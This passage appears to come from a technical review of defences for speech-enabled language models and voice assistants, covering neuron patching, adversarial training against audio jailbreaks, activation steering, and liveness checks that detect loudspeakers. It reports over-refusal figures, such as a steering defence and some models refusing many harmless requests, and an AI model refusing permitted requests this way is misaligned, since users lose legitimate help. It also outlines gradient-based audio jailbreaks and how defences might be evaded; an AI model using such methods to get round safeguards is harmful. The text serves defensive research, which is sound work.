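where L is the length of the sequence. If a neuron's activations are 0.2 and 0.5 on a clean sequence of length two, and 0.9 and 0.1 on the attacked version, ΔA is (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. SPIRIT selects the neurons with the highest values, from 0.1% to 20% of them, and changes their activations in one of three ways:

- Patching replaces each activation with its value from the clean recording.
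- Bias addition adds 1 to it.
- Pruning sets it to zero.

Patching worked best, and Djanibekov and colleagues report robustness of up to 99%. Patching 5% of the language model's neurons raised Qwen2-Audio's WER on clean speech from 2.64% to 3.15% and hardly changed the quality of its answers to ordinary questions (6.80 out of 10, compared with 6.77). The weakest noise setting they compared raised WER to 7.25%.

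The security and quality figures come from two different versions of the defence. Djanibekov and colleagues measured security by patching in activations from the original clean recordings, but they measured quality using denoised copies. A deployed system would have to use denoised copies because it does not have the clean recording. The security results therefore show what happens when the defender already has the original. Patching from a denoised copy may also work, since the denoiser alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, but with so few attacks left to stop, patching could add little except better answers.

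The scoring method could also make some versions look safer than they were. A program searched the answers for phrases that indicate compliance, so it could count a meaningless answer as safe. Adding a bias in the audio encoder achieved a high security score but raised the word error rate to 85.93%, which means the model could no longer recognise speech.

Djanibekov and colleagues argue that SPIRIT withstands a highly capable attacker because the attacks they tested used the model's gradients. But they computed those attacks on the unprotected model, and they report no test against attacks designed to get around SPIRIT. SPIRIT also triples the computation for each answer, not counting denoising.

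### Training the model to refuse attacked requests

Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, did attack their finished defence. They used adversarial training, with one difference from its use in speaker recognition. The attack and the training aim for different answers:

1. For each harmful request, search for a change to the recording that makes an agreeable answer more likely, such as one beginning with "Sure".
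2. Keep that change and adjust the model's weights so that a refusal becomes more likely.
3. After each pass through the harmful requests, train on harmless questions with helpful answers.

The third step is meant to keep the model useful. Alexos and colleagues used about four hours of synthetic speech for the harmful requests and up to 150 hours for the harmless ones. They trained two models, each combining a Conformer audio encoder with a language model, one of 800 million parameters and the other of 3 billion.

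The attackers had full access to each trained model. They set no limit on how much they could change the audio, but the change was more than 50 decibels quieter than the speech. The table shows what share of the larger model's answers were safe.

| Training | No attack | 50-step white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers only | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety training | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training | 100.0% | 71.2% |

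Adversarial training also improved the smaller model, though its best result under attack was only 33.3%, compared with 7.6% after ordinary safety training. Running the attacks for longer did little further damage to most models, which suggests that the search had nearly converged.

The improvement depended heavily on the amount of harmless speech. When Alexos and colleagues cut it from 150 hours to 25, the larger model gave safe answers only 18.2% of the time under attack, far less often than after ordinary safety training. They do not explain why. The smaller model did best with 50 hours, so more harmless speech was not always better.

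These percentages are also uncertain. The test used 66 requests, so the difference between 48.5% and 71.2% is 15 answers. Another language model judged which answers were unsafe, but it caught only 65% of the unsafe answers in a sample that people checked. The true rates of safe answers may therefore be lower for every model.

Alexos and colleagues did not test semantic or acoustic attacks, or report how often the trained models refused harmless requests. Their study gives the best evidence here of resistance to an informed attacker, but only for small changes to the waveform.

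### Do defences inside the model generalise better?

A defence inside the model can respond to the meaning of a request, unlike a filter on the waveform. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that models often contain the information needed to refuse even when a jailbreak succeeds. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. In the middle and later layers, these classifiers could distinguish successful jailbreaks from harmless requests, even though the models gave almost no probability to words that begin a refusal.

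Their defence, AEGIS, uses this information in two stages. A small network calculates a risk score g, between 0 and 1, from the activations in one middle layer. If g is above a threshold, the system changes the activations h in later layers:

h ← h + α · g · B(A(h))

Here A and B are small trained matrices that push the model towards refusal, and α sets how strongly they do so. AEGIS raises α until the answer meets a preset criterion for refusal. The original model's weights don't change.

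To test whether AEGIS generalises, Liao and colleagues trained it on two collections of jailbreaks and tested it on a third. Across six models and three collections, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 2.6%. When training included examples from the test collection, the share fell to 0.4%.

They also compared AEGIS with six other defences on Qwen2-Audio. RRS, OmniSteer and SARSteer act inside the model, as AEGIS does. *SARSteer* (2025) calculates how adding refusal text to the prompt changes the activations, removes the part of that change that would affect harmless requests, and adds the rest to the activations while the model answers. The first three columns of figures give the share of unsafe answers.

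| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | 36.8% |
| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | 48.8% |
| Transcribing with Whisper first | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | 38.2% |
| Defensive prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | 48.8% |
| RRS | 11.61% | 26.32% | 38.71% | 48.1% |
| OmniSteer | 12.21% | 17.02% | 42.96% | 37.6% |
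| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | 78.4% |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | 42.1% |

Defences that act inside the model were not enough on their own. OmniSteer had almost no effect, RRS made one result much worse, and SARSteer reduced unsafe answers partly by refusing requests in general, including more than three-quarters of harmless ones. Transcribing the speech first nearly eliminated unsafe answers on SACRED-Bench, which uses conversations between several speakers, but almost doubled them on JALMBench.

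AEGIS did best on all three collections, but its own designers ran the comparison. The test also seems to have put ALMGuard at a disadvantage, because the collections consist largely of jailbreaks that depend on wording, language or the arrangement of speakers, and ALMGuard had been much weaker against semantic attacks in its own paper.

AEGIS's results varied between models. With Voxtral Small, unsafe answers on an unfamiliar collection fell only from 22.8% to 13.2% in one case and from 18.9% to 10.3% in another. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.2% to 12.8%, compared with an average increase of about 7 percentage points across all six models.

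Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks on AEGIS itself. The network that calculates the risk score is an obvious target, since informed attackers got past the similar gate in DGAP, the purifier for synthetic-speech detectors.

No study here shows that a single defence both generalises across jailbreaks and resists adaptive attacks. The defence with the best evidence of generalising has not faced an adaptive attack, while the best evidence of resisting adaptive attacks comes from a defence tested only on small waveform changes. Defences inside the model also need access to its weights, so a company that rents a closed model can use only a guard, a prompt or audio processing.

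### Harmless requests that sound harmful

AEGIS's risk score may also depend partly on how unusual a recording is, because the harmless requests in its training were ordinary synthetic speech, while many of the jailbreaks involved several speakers or other languages. Testing it on harmless recordings that are as unusual as the jailbreaks would help show whether it does.

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) provides some suitable recordings, which combine speech that sounds harmful on its own with background sounds that make it harmless, such as those of an emergency response. People checked a sample of the combined recordings and judged 95.3% of it harmless in context. Twelve models without added defences each refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of these harmless requests.

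The benchmark also includes the same speech without the background, which a model should refuse. It combines the two results in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered:

score = 2 · R · (1 − O) / (R + 1 − O)

Here R is the share of harmful requests refused and O is the share of harmless requests refused. Qwen2-Audio scored 82.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48.0%. Calculating back from these scores gives a refusal rate of about 83% on harmful requests for both models, so Gemini's many extra refusals of harmless requests did not make it safer on this test.

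## Checking that a live person is speaking

An attacker can reach speech recognisers, voice-login systems and language models through a microphone, usually by playing audio from a loudspeaker. A liveness check tests whether a living person is producing the sound and ignores the fine detail of the waveform. It could therefore stop adversarial, replayed and synthetic speech, while a synthetic-speech detector covers only some of these. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues recorded only one defence as effective against adaptive attackers, and it was a liveness check.

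### Matching a command with the speaker's vibrations

Speech makes the skin of the face, throat and chest vibrate. Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017), in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, used this to build VAuth, which puts an accelerometer, a sensor that measures vibration, in a pair of glasses, earbuds or a necklace. The sensor records the wearer's vibrations while the voice assistant's microphone records the command. VAuth then compares the two recordings:

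1. Filter out slow body movements, convert both recordings to 8,000 samples a second and line them up in time.
2. Delete every part of the microphone recording during which the sensor picked up no vibration.
3. Divide the rest into segments. Delete any that last less than 20 milliseconds, lie outside the pitch range of the human voice or differ clearly between the two recordings.
4. Compare what remains. If it matches, send the cleaned microphone recording to the assistant. Otherwise, drop the command.

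The comparison slides one recording past the other and calculates their similarity at each time shift t:

h(t) = (v ⋆ m)(t) / √(‖v‖ · ‖m‖)

Here v is the vibration, m is the microphone recording, and ‖·‖ is a recording's total energy. The symbol ⋆ means multiplying the overlapping samples and adding the products. The largest value of h is 1 for recordings with the same shape and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A simple classifier makes the final decision from 1,001 values of h. The researchers trained it once, on 44 English speech sounds spoken by one of the team, so new users don't have to train it.

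Eighteen people each spoke 30 commands with the sensor in each of the three positions. VAuth accepted more than 97% of the commands on average, and jogging made little difference. Most failures came from two people who spoke softly while wearing the necklace. When the researchers paired the vibrations from one command with the sound of a different command by the same person, VAuth wrongly matched 0.09% of the pairs. VAuth took 364 milliseconds on average to accept a command and 319 to reject one.

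The match also depends on much more than the features a recogniser uses. Feng and colleagues rebuilt each command from its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, as an attacker might to make a sound that a recogniser understands but a person does not. In 99% of 3,240 comparisons, the rebuilt command failed to match the vibrations of the original.

The paper also argues that long commands are harder to match by accident. If T is the matching threshold and M is the average similarity of two unrelated speech sounds, the chance of wrongly matching a command of n sounds is at most

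exp(−2n(T − M)²)

With a gap of 0.2 between T and M, the limit is 45% for ten sounds and 2% for fifty. This limit covers only chance results, because it assumes the sounds are independent random draws, whereas an attacker can choose them.

### Small changes to a genuine command

VAuth is strongest when its wearer is silent, because the sensor then records no speech that could match a command from a loudspeaker. An attacker could try to make the sensor vibrate with sound, but even the loudest noise tested, 90 decibels, had no effect from more than 30 centimetres away.

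An attacker could instead add a small change to the sound while the wearer is speaking. Feng and colleagues say VAuth prevents command injection then, and their tests support this for separate commands and replayed clips. They did not test a faint adversarial change, such as a universal attack, added to the wearer's own words.

VAuth would probably miss a small adversarial change added to a live person's speech. If the change is 30 decibels quieter than the speech and unrelated to it, the similarity h falls by only about 0.05%. VAuth has to tolerate much larger differences because skin vibrations are a poor copy of the voice. In one of the paper's examples, a genuine segment had a similarity of 0.52. VAuth would correctly confirm that a person was speaking, but the recogniser would still receive the attack.

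VAuth should do better against the burst of sound that silences Whisper. The burst plays before the wearer's skin starts to vibrate, so the second step would delete the burst and pass on the command. Here VAuth would be a complete defence, although researchers usually class liveness checks as detection only.

### Sensing a loudspeaker's magnet

A loudspeaker makes sound by passing a current through a coil beside a permanent magnet. The coil and magnet both produce a magnetic field, but the human vocal tract does not. Most phones contain a magnetometer, the sensor used for the compass, so they can check for this field without extra hardware.

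Chen, Ren and colleagues, in *You Can Hear But You Cannot Steal* (2017), reported 100% accuracy with a method that detects loudspeakers by their magnets. The user speaks while moving the phone towards their mouth, so that the phone can estimate its distance from the sound source. Distance matters because a small magnet's field fades with roughly the cube of the distance, so at 12 centimetres it is about an eighth as strong as at 6. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes the method as reliable within 6 to 8 centimetres. An earphone's magnet can be too weak to sense even at close range, so the system also checks that the sound comes from an opening about the size of a mouth.

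Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MagLive*, removed the need to move the phone. Their system tracks how the magnetic field changes during each word and estimates the distance with the phone's two microphones. The energy E that a microphone receives falls with the square of its distance d from the source, so

E₁d₁² = E₂d₂²

If one microphone receives nine times as much energy as the other, it is a third as far from the source. If the delay between the sound's arrival at each microphone also shows that their distances from the source differ by 10 centimetres, the source must be 5 centimetres from one and 15 from the other. Sun and colleagues limited the source's distance to 6 centimetres because accuracy was best within that range.

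The researchers tested MagLive with 20 people and eight playback devices, including phones, a laptop and smart speakers. It wrongly accepted 0.36% of the loudspeaker samples and wrongly rejected 1.62% of the human ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on people and on loudspeakers, stayed above 98% when the researchers left each device out of training in turn to see how MagLive handled unfamiliar ones. It stayed close to 99% in a car and in a laboratory full of electronics.

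Those figures are mostly for single words. A real command contains several, and MagLive rejects the whole command if any word seems to come from a loudspeaker. This rule caught every command played through a loudspeaker, but the balanced accuracy of 97.33% implies that it also rejected about 5% of genuine ones. Quiet playback was harder to detect, and MagLive accepted 6.4% of the attacks played from a phone at a fifth of its full volume.

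### Checks that work across a room

A range of 6 centimetres suits a phone held near the mouth, but people talk to smart speakers from several metres away. Wi-Fi signals fill the room and change when someone moves, so they can help detect whether anyone is there. *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants* (2017), a study of Amazon's Alexa, notes that simple readings of signal strength mainly reveal large movements such as walking, and miss a wave of the hand. Movement is also weak evidence of who gave a command, because a recording can play while someone walks past and a genuine user may be sitting still.

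Many smart speakers contain a ring of microphones, which provides another source of evidence. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ArrayID, a system that compares the sound at each microphone. Li and colleagues had already described ArrayID in their 2023 survey, where they dated it to 2022.

ArrayID relies partly on what the researchers call an array fingerprint. In their model, a microphone at distance d_k from the source receives

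y_k = C · exp(−α · d_k) · s

where s is the original sound, C is a constant and α measures how quickly the air absorbs that sound. Taking logarithms and then the standard deviation across the microphones removes everything they have in common:

std(log y₁, ..., log y_N) = α · std(d₁, ..., d_N)

For a ring of microphones with a radius of 5 centimetres and a source at least a metre away, the standard deviation of the distances between the source and the microphones is about 3.5 centimetres, whatever the source's direction. The fingerprint therefore barely changes when the speaker moves around the room. With only two microphones, the standard deviation would range from 5 centimetres to almost zero, depending on the direction.

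This explains why the fingerprint is stable, but not why it separates people from loudspeakers. The model treats both as single points, so a perfect loudspeaker would have the same fingerprint as the person it imitates. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that neither is a point and attribute the difference in fingerprints to this. The evidence that ArrayID can tell people from loudspeakers therefore comes from its experiments, which used 20 people and 14 playback devices.

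| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People and devices that also appear in training | 99.84% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
| Speaker or loudspeaker moving | 98.2% |
| Background noise of 45 decibels | 98.8% |
| Background noise of 65 decibels | 86.3% |
| People absent from training, average | 92.97% |
| People absent from training, worst case | 74.53% |

ArrayID performed almost as well in an unfamiliar room, but worse on people it had not trained on. Most of this problem disappears if new users supply recordings of their own voice. ArrayID then caught 99.68% of attacks without having trained on any recordings of those users played through a loudspeaker. Meng and colleagues report error rates for each of the 14 devices, but the classifier had trained on recordings from the same devices, so these rates don't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar loudspeaker.

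Using several microphones seems to help. On a separate collection of recordings made indoors, outdoors and in vehicles, ArrayID was 97.78% accurate, compared with 84.37% for a check that used one microphone.

### Attacks on the check itself

In 2020, Shu Wang and colleagues designed an attack on single-microphone checks. They measured how a loudspeaker distorts speech and corrected recordings in advance, so that the sound at the target microphone resembled a live voice. ArrayID caught between 92.74% and 100% of such recordings, depending on the loudspeaker. But the recordings were corrected for only one microphone, and an attacker who knew about ArrayID would try to match the differences between all of its microphones.

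The tests with adversarial examples were easier still. ArrayID caught all 100 attempts with each of two attacks, and MagLive caught all 200 adversarial recordings played from one phone. Those attacks targeted speech or speaker recognition, so these were non-adaptive tests of the liveness checks. The results support the claim that one check can cover several kinds of attack, but they are weak evidence of how well a check would work against an attacker who is trying to pass as human.

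This matters most for MagLive, which uses two neural networks to extract features and a third to make its decision. Liu and colleagues' criticism of neural countermeasures therefore applies to it too. An attacker with MagLive's weights could compute which magnetic readings it would classify as human.

Producing those readings would be harder because the current in a loudspeaker creates both the sound and the magnetic field. Changing one also changes the other, and the sound still has to carry the command. Attackers who edit a file do not face this constraint. Only an adaptive test with real equipment could show how much protection it gives.

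VAuth's main advantage is probably that half of its evidence comes from a sensor on the user's skin, which a distant loudspeaker cannot reach. Its classifier is also much simpler, but an attacker can calculate a gradient for a simple classifier too.

### Where a liveness check cannot help

That advantage depends on people wearing the sensor. Feng and colleagues surveyed 952 users of voice assistants, and 70% said they would wear at least one version of VAuth. The earbuds were the most popular, at 48%. But the users answered just after the researchers had described the attacks to them. Before that, 86% had considered voice assistants secure. VAuth also confirms only that the wearer is speaking, so a thief can use stolen glasses until the owner disconnects them.

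The magnetometer checks only detect loudspeakers, so Chen, Ren and colleagues added ordinary speaker verification to stop human mimics. ArrayID may do better against mimics, since its features distinguished the 20 people in its tests with 99.88% accuracy. Language models have a related problem, because someone who reads a jailbreak aloud is a live speaker and would pass every check described here.

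Liveness checks cannot protect services that transcribe uploaded files, because these services receive only the recording, with no magnetic readings or skin vibrations, and usually without the separate channels of a microphone array. Detecting a loudspeaker would help little anyway, since broadcasts and recorded meetings may legitimately contain sound from one. A liveness check could also lock out people with disabilities who speak through a voice synthesiser.

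Feng and colleagues suggest that VAuth could work for telephone banking. It compares the voice with the vibrations from its sensor using only frequencies below 4,000 hertz, which is close to the range of an ordinary telephone line. A bank normally receives a single channel of compressed sound, so it would have to receive the vibrations as well, and refuse voice login to anyone who called without the sensor.

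Blocking an attack does little harm if the user said nothing, as when a television plays a hidden command. If an attacker has altered the user's own speech, blocking the attack usually also blocks the command the user intended. VAuth can remove interference between words, but where the attack overlaps the user's voice, it has to keep both or delete both.
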